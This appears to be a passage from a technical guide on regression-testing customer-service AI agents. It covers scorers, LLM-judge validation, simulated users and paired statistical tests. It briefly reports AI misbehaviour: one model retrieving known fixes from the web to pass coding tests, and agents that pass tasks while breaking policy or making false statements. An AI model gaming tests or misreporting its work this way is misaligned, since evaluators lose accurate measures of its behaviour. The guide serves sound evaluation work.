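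Resetting doesn't help when the starting state lets the agent find the answer. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* examined coding tests built from real bugs that people had since fixed. An automated audit classified 63% of the successful runs by Anthropic's Opus 4.8 as having retrieved the known fix, mostly from the web and sometimes from the project's own history. When the team removed the history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Losing legitimate lookups could explain some of that drop, but the older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point under the same restrictions.

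Trials can also fail together because they share a machine. Suppose the shop runs its 200 tasks on ten machines, 20 to each, and one machine runs out of memory. The pass rate drops by up to ten points for a reason unrelated to the agent. The standard error in the previous section assumes independent trials, so it would make that drop look like strong evidence of a regression. The harness should label such failures as infrastructure errors and rerun the affected trials.

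### How much the machine matters

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* compared six resource settings on Terminal-Bench 2.0, using the same model and tasks for each. At the strictest setting, the system killed a task's container (its isolated software environment) as soon as it exceeded the recommended memory. The loosest setting had no cap.

Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% of tasks at the strictest setting to 2.1% with three times the recommended resources, and to 0.5% with no cap. The success rate stayed within noise up to the threefold setting, because most of the tasks that crashed would have failed anyway. With no cap, errors fell by another 1.6 points but success rose by almost 4, so the extra memory was helping agents solve tasks. The success rate was 6 points higher with no cap than at the strictest setting. In one statistics task, some models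 start by installing large data-science packages, which fails under a tight memory limit before they have written any code. On SWE-bench, whose bug-fixing tasks need less memory, five times the memory raised the success rate by only 1.54 points.

Anthropic recommends giving each task a guaranteed amount of memory and a separate, higher limit at which the system kills the task. The two should be close enough that scores at either level differ only by noise. The company advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the set-ups match. Pass rates also seemed to vary with the time of day, though Anthropic didn't measure this. A team comparing two agent configurations can avoid much of this variation by alternating their trials on the same machines during the same hours.

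Terminal-Bench's maintainers used Anthropic's method to set new limits for version 4.0, including eight hours per task, so that frontier models rarely run out of time. That makes sense for measuring what a model can do, but a shop whose production system cuts the agent off after two minutes should keep that limit in its regression suite, because for a customer a timeout is a failure. The maintainers also have a useful rule for updates: changes to tasks or resources require new trials, changes to scorers require only rescoring the old ones, and changes to documentation require neither.

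### Simulated users

The agent's score depends partly on which model plays Dana. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) kept the agent fixed and had seven models play the customer in 375 tasks. The agent's average score ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%. In 24.4% of the successful conversations, the simulated customer had broken its own instructions, most often by giving information before the agent asked for it. These early disclosures hardly changed the pass rate, but the agent made about one fewer tool call in successful conversations that included them. If the simulated Dana gives her postcode in her first message, the kettle task no longer tests whether the agent remembers to ask for it.

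Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared simulated customers with people in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They recruited 451 people to play the customer in 165 tasks from τ-bench, then ran the same agent with 31 simulators. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often when most general-purpose models played the customer, up to 77.8%. People wrote tersely, with three words or fewer in 29% of their messages, compared with 1% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. In a task about returning an air purifier, the simulator finished in three turns, while the person took eight, including one to say "I am not sure" when asked which order it was.

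The participants were paid US residents playing a role, so real customers may also differ from them. In a trial on 50 tasks, instructing a simulator to be vaguer and less patient made it more like people in some ways and less in others, and its overall resemblance to them fell.

Newer models haven't closed the gap. In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) report success rates of 82.4% to 84.4% when three frontier models acted as users, compared with 63.6% with people. The human figure is the same as the one Zhou and colleagues collected with an older agent, so part of the difference may reflect a better agent. A small model that Phan and colleagues trained to imitate users came closer to the human results than any of the frontier models.

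The errors aren't uniform either. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, sorted retail tasks into difficulty groups and calculated

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_i w_i \left| s_i^{\text{human}} - s_i^{\text{sim}} \right| ,$$

where $s_i$ is the agent's success rate in group $i$ with human or simulated users and $w_i$ is the group's share of the human conversations. The average gap was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English, with whom the agent also succeeded less often. Simulation underestimated success on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on moderate ones. Part of that pattern would appear even with a perfect simulator, because the researchers sorted the tasks by five simulated runs each, and tasks that failed all five were probably unlucky.

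Simulated users are therefore more useful for comparing two versions than for forecasting a success rate. But if the simulator volunteers everything, even a comparison will miss the harm from a change that stops the agent from asking questions. The shop should treat a new model for the simulated customer like any other edit to the suite, and read some conversations to check that Dana follows her instructions. Zhou and colleagues suggest having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking of agents stays the same.

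### Matching the test build to production

Anthropic advises that the agent under test should work in roughly the same way as the one in production. A difference between the two can hide a fault entirely, as an internal build once did at Anthropic, in a case that a later section describes. Before a release run, the team can check the following:

- The model receives the same prompt. Compare the complete text that each build sends, including tool definitions and anything the program inserts at run time, because the template in the code repository may differ from it.
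- Feature flags, the switches that turn parts of the software on for some users, have the settings that customers get. If a tenth of customers have a different setting, test that one too.
- Timeouts, retries, turn limits, output length, memory and reasoning effort match production.
- The test account has the same permissions. If it has administrator rights, `issue_refund` may accept a payment that production would refuse, and the suite will never test how the agent handles the refusal.
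- The data are the right age. Dana's kettle arrived nine days before the test, but if the database stores a fixed delivery date and the agent sees today's date, the kettle will be 31 days old in 22 days' time. The correct outcome will then change from a refund to no refund, and a correct agent will fail. The harness should either fix the date the agent sees or shift every stored date at each reset.

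## Scoring outcomes and trajectories

Once a trial ends, a scorer determines whether it passed. Anthropic advises teams to score with code where possible, with a language model where code won't work, and with people sparingly, mostly to check the automated scorers. Most suites combine several of the following.

| Scorer | When it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| State check, which compares the final database or files with the expected ones | The task has one correct end state, or a few that its author can list | Ignores how the agent got there and what it told the customer |
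| Code test, which runs a program the agent wrote | The agent produces software | Covers only the behaviour that the tests exercise |
| Rule on tool calls | Policy requires or forbids a particular step | Fails valid routes if it is too strict |
| LLM judge with a rubric (written criteria) | The answer depends on meaning, such as tone or whether a promise has any basis | Makes errors, which can vary with the judge's prompt and the agent's style |
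| Human review | Experts need to settle what a good result is, or to check a judge | Slow and expensive, and reviewers disagree |

Code tests can miss a lot, even though they look like the most objective scoring method. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, cite a study by the research organisation METR of fixes that had passed SWE-bench's tests. The projects' maintainers would have rejected nearly half of them, often because the code was hard to read or broke the project's conventions.

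### A full scorer for the kettle task

The function below scores one trial of the kettle task. The harness gives it the database before and after the trial, the list of tool calls with their results, and the agent's final reply. The function first strips timestamps and generated ID numbers from the database, because these differ in every run.

```python
import copy, re

# Accepts "$42", "$42.00" and "42 dollars"; rejects "$420" and "$42.50"
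AMOUNT = re.compile(r"(?<![\d.,])42(\.00)?(?![\d.,]*\d)")

def score(before, after, calls, reply):
    # Outcome: one refund, a matching order status, no other change
    expected = copy.deepcopy(before)
    expected["orders"]["5521"]["status"] = "refunded"
    expected["refunds"] = [{"order": "5521", "amount": 42.00}]

    # Trajectory: one required event and one forbidden kind of read
    verified, verified_first, own_orders_only = False, True, True
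    for call in calls:
        if call.tool == "verify_identity":
            if (call.args["customer"] == "Dana Ruiz"
                    and call.result == "confirmed"):
                verified = True
        elif call.tool == "issue_refund" and not verified:
            verified_first = False
        elif call.tool == "look_up_order":
            order = before["orders"].get(call.args["order"])
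            if order and order["customer"] != "Dana Ruiz":
                own_orders_only = False

    checks = {
        "outcome": after == expected,
        "verified_first": verified_first,
        "own_orders_only": own_orders_only,
        "amount_stated": bool(AMOUNT.search(reply)),
    }
    return all(checks.values()), checks
```

The state comparison covers every table, so it fails a run that issues a second refund, refunds the wrong order or alters an address. It can't detect the agent opening another customer's order, because reading leaves the database unchanged. The loop over the tool calls catches that, while still allowing the agent to look up Dana's own earlier orders.

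The function returns the four results along with the verdict. Anthropic recommends partial credit for tasks with several parts, since an agent that verifies the customer and then fails to issue the refund is better than one that fails immediately. Separate results show this partial progress without letting a polite reply make up for a missing identity check. A tone judge's score can be reported alongside them.

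The scorer also needs tests. It should pass the reference solution and fail copies of it that each contain one deliberate fault, such as a missing `verify_identity` call, a refund of $24 instead of $42, or a look-up of someone else's order. Even then, all four checks pass if the agent issues the refund and then writes "I'm unable to refund the $42". To catch that error, a person or a model has to read the message.

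### Whether to grade the path

Two of the four checks grade the agent's path, and teams disagree about how strictly to do this. Anthropic says that grading the result is often better. It describes a common instinct to require particular tool calls in a particular order, but found such tests too rigid because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers didn't foresee.

Requiring a fixed sequence of steps can flag many apparently sound runs. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) tested two checkers on a simulated refund desk with a written procedure: verify the customer, look up the order, read the policy, confirm eligibility, then pay. One checker enforced eight separate rules on matters such as amounts and the order of particular steps, while a stricter one required the whole sequence. On scripted runs, the stricter checker caught all 50 in which a repeated order look-up had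 replaced the policy look-up, and it flagged no correct runs. But when a language model did the work, the stricter checker flagged 27 of the 47 runs that the eight-rule checker had passed. Some of those may have been real lapses, because none of the eight rules requires reading the policy. Still, a team that had to investigate more than half of its apparently sound runs would soon start ignoring the flags.

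Path checks can catch serious lapses that a correct result hides. At the same refund desk, the payment tool, like a real payment service, pays out even if the agent never checked eligibility. If the agent skips the check and gives an eligible customer a full-price refund, the final refund and the reply are the same as in a correct run. But the next customer, who isn't eligible, gets paid too. Kirgis and colleagues use similar reasoning to reject the view that "a win is a win". They argue that a test is supposed to predict how the agent will behave elsewhere, and a success that depended on luck is a poor predictor.

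Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, tried to measure how common such hidden lapses are. They ran three models on τ-bench's retail and airline tasks, four times each, and had GPT-5 review every trajectory against the written policy. A success counted only if the agent also followed the policy, described it correctly, reported data accurately, did what it said it had done, respected the customer's wishes and answered their questions. Between 27% and 78% of the original successes failed at least one of these checks. The ranking in retail also changed, with Mistral-Large-3 falling from 68% to 16%, below Kimi-K2-Thinking, which fell from 61% to 27%.

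Those figures overstate the problem if the concern is forbidden actions. In the airline tasks, actions that broke policy made up only 24% to 35% of the violations, and most of the others were false or inaccurate statements. The scoring also treats every violation as equally serious, which Cao and colleagues list as a limitation. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) has a similar problem. It found a procedural violation in 48 of 58 runs with a perfect score on τ-bench's successor, but one of its main examples is an agent that broke the protocol by sending text and a tool call in the same message, which would hardly matter to a customer.

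The two sides are closer than they sound. Anthropic's own sample refund task requires an identity check, and nothing in the case for path checks requires a fixed sequence. A reasonable test for the shop is whether it would object to a missing or extra step even if the right customer got the right amount. It would object to a skipped identity check, but not to a second look at the order. Rules that pass this test usually take one of a few forms:

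- An event must happen, such as a call to `verify_identity` that returns a confirmation.
- One event must come before another. Every `issue_refund` needs a successful `verify_identity` somewhere earlier, with any number of other calls between them.
- An event must never happen, such as reading another customer's order.
- An event may happen only so often, or only with certain arguments, such as one refund of no more than the order's price.

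Under these rules an agent can verify Dana before or after looking up the order, and it can check an older order along the way. It fails only if it pays before verifying her. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) used only four constraints to review full τ-bench trajectories for safety: no unauthorised changes, correct amounts, identity verification, and no giving in to customers who try to get around the policy. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation.

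Outcome checks can also be too narrow. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed a trial after finding a loophole in an airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the task's author had planned. Whoever owns the policy would have to decide whether the airline would want that solution to pass.

### Validating an LLM judge

Some checks, such as whether a reply is clear or makes an unsupported promise, need a judge. Anthropic recommends writing a clear rubric, using a separate judge for each quality, and allowing the answer "Unknown" when the trajectory doesn't contain enough information. "Does the reply promise anything that no tool result or policy text supports?" is a better question than "Is this a good reply?" because two people are more likely to agree on the answer.

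The team then has to measure how often the judge is wrong by comparing its verdicts with human labels on a sample of trajectories. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) offers a good design. Three experts labelled all 100 trajectories in a sample, 20 from each of five agent configurations, without seeing the judge's verdicts. They had the same information as the judge, so disagreements couldn't come from different evidence. Kirgis and colleagues add that the sample should, where possible, exclude trajectories that the team used to refine the rubric.

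The human labels aren't perfect either. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), nine graduate students labelled 931 runs by agents that operate phones. Before they discussed their differences, pairs of them agreed 88.4% of the time on whether a run had succeeded.

A single agreement rate can be misleading. If 90% of the shop's replies are good, a judge that passes everything agrees with the experts 90% of the time but catches none of the bad replies. The team should therefore report both the share of good runs that the judge fails and the share of bad runs that it passes. The second is hard to estimate from a random sample, because 100 trajectories would contain only about ten bad ones. If the judge passes two of those ten, the 95% confidence interval for its true error rate runs from about 3% to 56%. If it passes 20 of 100 bad runs, the interval narrows to between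 13% and 29%. The team therefore needs to collect more bad runs, either from past incidents or by planting failures.

Mohammadi planted 300 faults in correct runs and found that even a decent catch rate can mean nothing. A judge that saw only the request and the final reply flagged 34% to 76% of the runs for four types of fault that don't change the reply at all. It couldn't have detected them, and it flagged the matching correct runs just as often. The informative figure is the difference,

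$$\Delta = \text{flag rate on faulty runs} - \text{flag rate on the same runs without the fault},$$

which was zero here. When the same model saw the whole trajectory and had instructions to check each step, it flagged all 200 of those faults and none of 100 correct runs. Yet it missed 41 of 50 runs in which the reply contained an invented promise. A smaller model flagged every correct run. These were small models and artificial faults, so the rates won't carry over to other judges, but any team can use the pairing.

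*To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested several judges on 292 real runs by web-browsing agents. Experts had labelled 32% of the runs successful. The general-purpose language models among the judges were right 77% to 89% of the time when they passed a run, but they passed only 35% to 65% of the successful runs. These figures imply that they passed at most about 9% of the failed runs, so they were far more likely to reject a successful run than to pass a failed one. They detected needless repetition well but unintended side effects poorly, although only 19 runs had side effects.

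*iPrefBench* (2026) reports much better results for a judge that checked phone agents against specific criteria. The judge agreed with human labels on 97.0% of tasks in a sample of 100 trajectories, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.94. The agents and tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but narrower questions plausibly explain part of the gap.

A judge's validation holds only for the setup that was tested, including the model version, the prompt, the rubric and the software that runs the model. When Mohammadi reran the reply-only judge two months later with the same prompt on a newer version of that software, the range fell from 34% to 76% down to 20% to 26%.

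If the shop has to change its judge, perhaps because the provider retires the model, it should first run the new judge on the labelled sample, then use it to rescore the old agent version's stored trajectories. Otherwise, different judges will have scored the old and new agents, and the shop couldn't tell whether a difference in scores came from the agent or the judge.

### Judge error that differs between versions

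An imperfect judge can still be useful for comparisons. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, argues that when a judge rates a model before and after a change, its biases cancel as long as they are the same both times. If the biases differ, a regression can look like an improvement.

Suppose the shop uses a judge to decide whether the agent answers policy questions correctly. The judge passes 95% of correct answers from both versions. It also passes 20% of the old version's incorrect answers but 40% of the new one's, perhaps because the new model states its mistakes more fluently. The results for 1,000 answers from each version are as follows.

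| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers | 800 | 780 |
| Good answers that the judge passes | 760 | 741 |
| Bad answers | 200 | 220 |
| Bad answers that the judge passes | 40 | 88 |
| True pass rate | 80.0% | 78.0% |
| Measured pass rate | 80.0% | 82.9% |

A fall of 2 points looks like a rise of 2.9. In general, if $p$ is the true pass rate, $s$ the share of good answers that the judge passes and $q$ the share of bad answers that it passes, the measured rate is

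$$m = s\,p + q\,(1-p).$$

If $q$ had been 20% for both versions, the new one would have scored 78.5%. The measured fall would have been too small but in the right direction. The old version's measured rate is exactly correct only because 40 wrong passes happen to offset 40 wrong failures. A team that validated the judge on the old version alone, comparing only the measured and true pass rates, would have concluded that the judge was accurate.

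*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) works out the general case and gives an example in the other direction. In the example, a judge that is 3 points less likely to recognise the new version's good outputs makes a real gain of 2 points look like a loss of a quarter of a point. Adding tasks makes this estimate more precise but doesn't correct the error. If the team knows only that the judge's accuracy differs by at most 3 points between the versions, the apparent loss is consistent with any true change from a fall of 3.8 points to a rise of 3.2.

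One documented cause is that language models tend to favour text they wrote themselves, so the risk is greatest when a team swaps the agent's model. Kaplan recommends a null test, which compares two samples from the same model and should show no difference. This measures noise well, but it can't reveal a bias between versions, because both samples come from the same version.

The remedy is to have people label answers from both versions and estimate $s$ and $q$ for each. The team can then solve for the true rate:

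$$p = \frac{m-q}{s-q}, \qquad \text{for the new version} \quad \frac{0.829-0.40}{0.95-0.40} = 0.78 .$$

This removes the bias but adds uncertainty. With 50 labelled bad answers from the new version, the standard error of $q$ is about 7 points, which by itself gives the corrected pass rate a standard error of about 2.8 points, more than the fall the team wants to detect. Reducing this error to half a point would take around 1,500 labelled bad answers. For small changes, the shop is better off using a state check or a rule wherever one would work, and should treat a small gain measured by a judge as unproven.

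### Faults in scorers and answer keys

Grading code can be wrong too. CORE-Bench asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on it and later 95%. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that replacing the benchmark developers' own scaffold (the tools and control logic around the model) with Claude Code raised the score from 42% to 78%, and corrections to nine tasks raised it to 95%. Most of the gain therefore came from the change of scaffold, although Anthropic's account focuses mainly on faulty grading and unclear tasks. The leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, still lists both the automatic score and the manually corrected one.

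The grading fault is easy to repeat by accident. The developers had run each task three times by hand and accepted any answer within a 95% prediction interval around their results. When all three runs gave the same number, the interval had zero width, and the scorer failed answers over tiny rounding differences. In Anthropic's example, it rejected "96.12" because the reference value was "96.124991…". Other tasks had more than one valid reading, and one relied on a dataset that was no longer online.

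When the benchmark was new, the best agents scored about 20% and hardly anyone noticed these faults. They became apparent once a strong agent began to solve tasks by correct methods the developers hadn't expected. A team that upgrades its model can run into the same problem and mistake the scorer's faults for a regression.

The airline part of τ-bench had worse problems. Rabanser and colleagues left out 24 of its 50 tasks because an earlier audit by a team at Amazon had found errors in them. Kirgis and colleagues audited the same tasks before they knew of that work and found 25 faulty ones. Nine had expected actions that broke the airline's written policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading, such as a passenger whose name didn't match the records. The two audits flagged only 20 tasks in common.

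When Kirgis and colleagues removed the faulty tasks, the average share of tasks that an agent passed in all five trials rose from 20.8% to 40.0% across 13 agents. This implies that agents had passed, on average, only about 1.6% of the faulty tasks in all five trials. Those tasks made up nearly half the suite and were almost useless for detecting regressions, because scores can't fall much on tasks that no version passes reliably.

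The faults also affect the results of Cao and colleagues. Where the answer key breaks the policy, an agent can succeed only by breaking it too, which inflates the count of successes with hidden violations. The faults can't be the main explanation, because the worst rate in the retail tasks was almost as high as the worst rate in the airline tasks.

Kirgis and colleagues looked for suspect tasks by picking out those that agents passed less than 5% of the time and those that stronger models failed more often than weaker ones. They also gave two language models the policy, the answer key and the trajectories of failed runs, and asked whether the agent or the task was at fault. One model found 23 of the 25 faulty tasks but also flagged 12 sound ones; the other found 24 and flagged 9 sound ones. The shop could use a model to flag suspect tasks this way, then have the person who owns the refund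 policy read the trajectories for each one before anyone edits the task or the agent.

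## Deciding whether the new version is worse

Even with sound tasks and correct scorers, an agent's pass rate usually varies at least slightly between runs of the suite, whether or not the version has changed. Before blocking a release over a lower score, the team needs to know how large a drop could occur by chance alone.

### Why identical configurations give different results

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each from a list of possible tokens and their probabilities. The temperature setting controls how random that choice is. Even at temperature 0, where the model always takes the most probable token, the same input can produce different outputs. Computers round the results of arithmetic, and the rounding depends on the order of the operations, which varies with the hardware and with how many requests the server processes in one batch.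 When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks.

Each token a model generates depends on the ones before it, so one changed token can lead to a different tool call, a different result and a different next step. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) gives an example from Django, a web framework. Two runs at temperature 0 matched for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run looked in a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and fixed the bug.

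They also measured how much this affects scores. They paired each of three open-weight models with each of two scaffolds and ran every pair at temperature 0 and at the model's usual temperature, which made 12 set-ups. They ran each set-up ten times on the 500 bug-fixing tasks of SWE-bench Verified, producing 60,000 trajectories. The gap between a set-up's best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points, so a team that ran the benchmark once could have reported either score or one in between.

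Setting the temperature to 0 didn't reduce the spread of scores in any of the six comparisons. In four, the scores were more spread out than at the usual temperature, though ten runs give only a rough estimate of spread. For one model, the median point at which two runs diverged moved from token 5 to token 56, which is still very early in a long trajectory. The same model's average score fell from 31.4% to 20.4% with one of the scaffolds. A team that sets the temperature to 0 only for its tests may therefore be testing a noticeably different agent from the one its customers use.

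Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many full runs of the benchmark each version needs for an 80% chance of detecting a given difference, at the usual 5% significance level. The columns show the lowest, median and highest standard deviation they observed between runs.

| True difference | 0.7 points | 1.5 points | 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 runs | 36 runs | 51 runs |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
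| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 | 1 |

These figures apply to 500 tasks. With the same variability per task, a suite of 200 would have a standard deviation of about 2.4 points instead of 1.5 and would need two and a half times as many runs for the same precision. The study covers only coding and uses models well behind today's best. Neither scaffold summarised old context, so the results can't show how a memory policy affects the variation.

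### Noise from trials and noise from tasks

Repeating the same 500 tasks also leaves out a source of error, because another 500 tasks of the same kind would have given a different score. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this data noise and the variation between repeated trials prediction noise. If $p_i$ is the agent's true probability of passing task $i$ and $\bar p$ is the average over $N$ tasks, the variance of a single result splits into two parts:

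$$\bar p(1-\bar p) \;=\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i-\bar p)^2}_{\text{tasks}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}_{\text{trials}} .$$

One of the agents in the previous study averaged 34.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. The total variance per task is $0.344 \times 0.656 = 0.226$. Variation between runs accounts for half of this, $500 \times 0.015^2 = 0.113$. The choice of tasks accounts for the other half and adds another 1.5 points of uncertainty, which rerunning the same tasks would not reveal or reduce.

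Whether a team should count task noise depends on what it wants to know. A sample of last month's conversations represents all the conversations the agent will have, so both task noise and trial noise matter. For a regression suite built from past incidents, the useful question is whether the agent got worse on those tasks, so only trial noise matters.

Running both versions on the same tasks removes much of the task noise. A task that is hard for one version is usually hard for the other, so its difficulty largely cancels when the team subtracts one result from the other. Wang illustrates the gain with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for two models that each solve about half:

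| Comparison | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|
| Separate sets of problems, one trial each | 11 points |
| Same problems, one trial each | 8 points |
| Same problems, averaged over many trials | 2 to 4 points |

Averaging helps so much because, once the comparison is paired, trial noise is usually larger than task noise. This gap is widest when the two systems are closely related. Wang compared two models trained from the same starting point and found that, on SWE-bench Verified, the standard error from tasks was only about a sixth of that from trials. The same is probably true of two agent versions that share a model and differ by a paragraph of prompt, although Wang didn't test such pairs.

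### Comparing the versions task by task

Suppose the shop samples 200 recent conversations, turns them into tasks and runs each version once on every task.

| | New version passes | New version fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 158 | 22 | 180 |
| Old version fails | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 170 | 30 | 200 |

The pass rate fell from 90% to 85%. Both versions got the same result on 166 tasks, so only the other 34 help show which is better. The new version failed 22 of these that the old one passed, and passed 12 that the old one failed. If the versions were equally good, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as 22 to 12, in either direction, would be 0.12. This calculation is the exact form of McNemar's test, the standard test for paired pass-or-fail results.

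An interval is more informative. With $b$ tasks broken and $c$ fixed out of $N$, the change in the pass rate and its standard error are

$$\hat d = \frac{c-b}{N} = -0.05, \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{(b+c) - \frac{(b-c)^2}{N}} = \frac{\sqrt{33.5}}{200} = 0.029 .$$

The 95% interval is $\hat d \pm 1.96\,\mathrm{SE}$, or −10.7 to +0.7 points. If the shop had treated the paired results as two unrelated samples, the interval would have been wider, from −11.5 to +1.5 points.

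When only the overall scores are available, Wang suggests estimating the standard error of a paired difference with that of a single score, since the two are about the same on many benchmarks. For an agent that passes 90% of 200 tasks, this estimate is 2.1 points. The shop's results give 2.9 points, so the estimate can't replace counting the changes.

With several trials per task, the shop can average each version's scores on each task, subtract one average from the other, and calculate the standard error from the 200 differences. It should not count every trial as a separate pair, because ten trials of the kettle task provide little information about performance on the gift-card tasks.

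### "Not significant" doesn't mean "no worse"

A p-value of 0.12 is not enough reason to record "no regression" and ship, even though it is above the conventional threshold of 0.05, because the new version could still be worse. The interval includes a fall of 10 points, and with this much noise, a true fall of 5 points would reach significance only about two times in five.

Significance tests are more likely to miss a regression when the suite is small. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) points out that the exact paired test can't reach significance at the 5% level if fewer than six tasks change outcome, even if they all change in the same direction. On a suite of 60 tasks, a new version could break five and fix none, a loss of more than 8 percentage points, without the result being significant. Blocking a release only when the drop is significant therefore gives teams an incentive to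 test on fewer tasks.

*Humans vs. Machines* (2026), which compares AI agents with people at analysing compiled software, states the principle plainly: "A difference test cannot show that two groups are the same." It uses a non-inferiority test instead, which reverses the burden of proof. The team decides in advance on a margin $\delta$, the largest fall it would accept, and assumes that the new version is worse by at least that much until the data show otherwise. The new version passes if

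$$\hat d - 1.645\,\mathrm{SE} > -\delta ,$$

where 1.645 corresponds to a one-sided 5% risk of passing a version that is worse by exactly the margin. For the shop, the left side is −9.8 points. With a margin of 3 points, the new version fails the test by a long way.

Failing the test doesn't prove that the new version is worse. The matching 90% interval, with 5% in each tail, separates the cases. With a margin of 3 points, the decisions would be:

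| 90% interval for the change | Decision |
|---|---|
| −1.5 to +2.0 | Ship |
| −2.4 to −0.4 | Ship: the fall is probably real but within the margin |
| −9.8 to −0.2 (the shop's result) | Undecided: the fall could be trivial or serious |
| −11.0 to −4.0 | Block |

The shop's interval just excludes zero, but the exact one-sided test gives a p-value of 0.06. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) reports a similar disagreement in a comparison of two models on a public leaderboard, where the approximate test gave 0.049 and the exact test gave 0.054. If the choice of formula changes whether a result is significant, the result is too close to the threshold to decide whether to release.

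A margin also has to be large enough for the suite to test. *CoVeR* (2026), a study of a more efficient way to check the work of search agents, set a 1-point margin on one group of questions and got an interval from −1.2 to +0.8 points. The paper leaves the comparison open and calls the result "a power statement rather than an observed loss". The average had hardly changed, but the test set was too small to rule out a drop slightly larger than the margin.

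### How many trials a decision needs

The number of independent trials per version needed to detect a fall from $p_{\text{old}}$ to $p_{\text{new}}$ is

$$n = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha}+z_{1-\beta})^2\,\bigl[p_{\text{old}}(1-p_{\text{old}})+p_{\text{new}}(1-p_{\text{new}})\bigr]}{(p_{\text{old}}-p_{\text{new}})^2},$$

where $\alpha$ is the accepted risk of a false alarm, $\beta$ the risk of missing the fall, and $z$ the matching points of the normal distribution. For a one-sided 5% test with 80% power, $z_{1-\alpha}+z_{1-\beta} = 1.645+0.842 = 2.49$. Detecting a fall from 90% to 85% then takes about 540 trials per version, and a fall from 90% to 88% takes about 3,000. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the cost.

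In a paired design, the variance of the task-by-task differences replaces the square bracket. In the shop's example that variance is 0.1675, which reduces the number of trials from 540 to about 415. Kotawala found larger reductions when comparing 40 pairs of models on public benchmarks, where pairing cut the required number of questions by a median factor of 2.15. Kotawala also warns of a common mistake with sample-size calculators, which is to multiply the figure for unpaired data by one minus the correlation between the versions. For three of five standard formulas and tools, this gives half the correct number.

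Repeated trials can partly make up for a shortage of tasks. With $K$ trials per task for each version, the standard error of the difference is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{tasks}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{trials}}}{K}\right)} .$$

Suppose the shop's paired variance of about 0.17 is 0.03 from tasks and 0.14 from trials. For 80% power, the standard error must be at most the margin divided by 2.49. With 200 tasks and a 5-point margin, three trials per task are enough. No number of trials is enough for a 3-point margin, because the variance from tasks alone is slightly too large. The shop would have to write more tasks or limit its conclusion to the 200 it has. If it limits its conclusion, the variance from tasks no longer counts and five trials per task are enough.

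For the same total number of trials, new tasks are always at least as useful as repeats for predicting performance on other conversations. But the tasks have to differ from each other. If the shop's 200 tasks are 40 incidents with five variants each, the variants of an incident will tend to pass or fail together. The standard correction divides the number of tasks by $1+(m-1)r$, where $m$ is the group size and $r$ is the correlation within groups. With $r = 0.2$, the 200 tasks give about as much information as 111 independent ones. The effect can be much larger in big groups. When Kotawala grouped the questions of the MMLU-Pro knowledge test by subject, the number of questions needed to separate two neighbouring models rose from 432 to 13,621, because most of the gap between them came from a few subjects.

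A team can save some runs by measuring noise mainly on the old version. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents*, ran each of their baselines three times, including Claude Code with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6. They ran some of the modified agents only once, assumed the same noise for those, and required stronger evidence. When they checked this assumption on nine modified set-ups that they had repeated, eight were no noisier than their baselines. Still, a change that adds retries or sub-agents could alter the noise, so the shop should repeat trials of that version before relying on the shortcut.

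### Three verdicts and early stopping

AgentAssay, the testing framework in which Bhardwaj formalises regression, returns pass, fail or inconclusive for each test. When the requirement is an absolute pass rate, say 85%, the test passes if the whole confidence interval is above that rate, fails if the whole interval is below it, and is inconclusive if the interval includes it. An agent that passes 45 of 50 trials has an interval from about 79% to 96%, so the verdict is inconclusive. It is still inconclusive at 90 of 100, but at 180 of 200 the lower end is just above 85% and the test passes.

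AgentAssay's rule for comparing versions is weaker than the non-inferiority test. It returns a pass when the fall isn't significant and the test had enough trials to detect a fall of size $\delta$. Suppose $\delta$ is 5 points, each version gets 540 trials, and the pass rate drops from 90% to 87%. The one-sided p-value is about 0.06 and the power is 80%, so the verdict is a pass. But the lower confidence limit on the change is −6.2 points, so the true fall could exceed the 5 points the team said it wouldn't tolerate, and the new version would not have passed the non-inferiority test.

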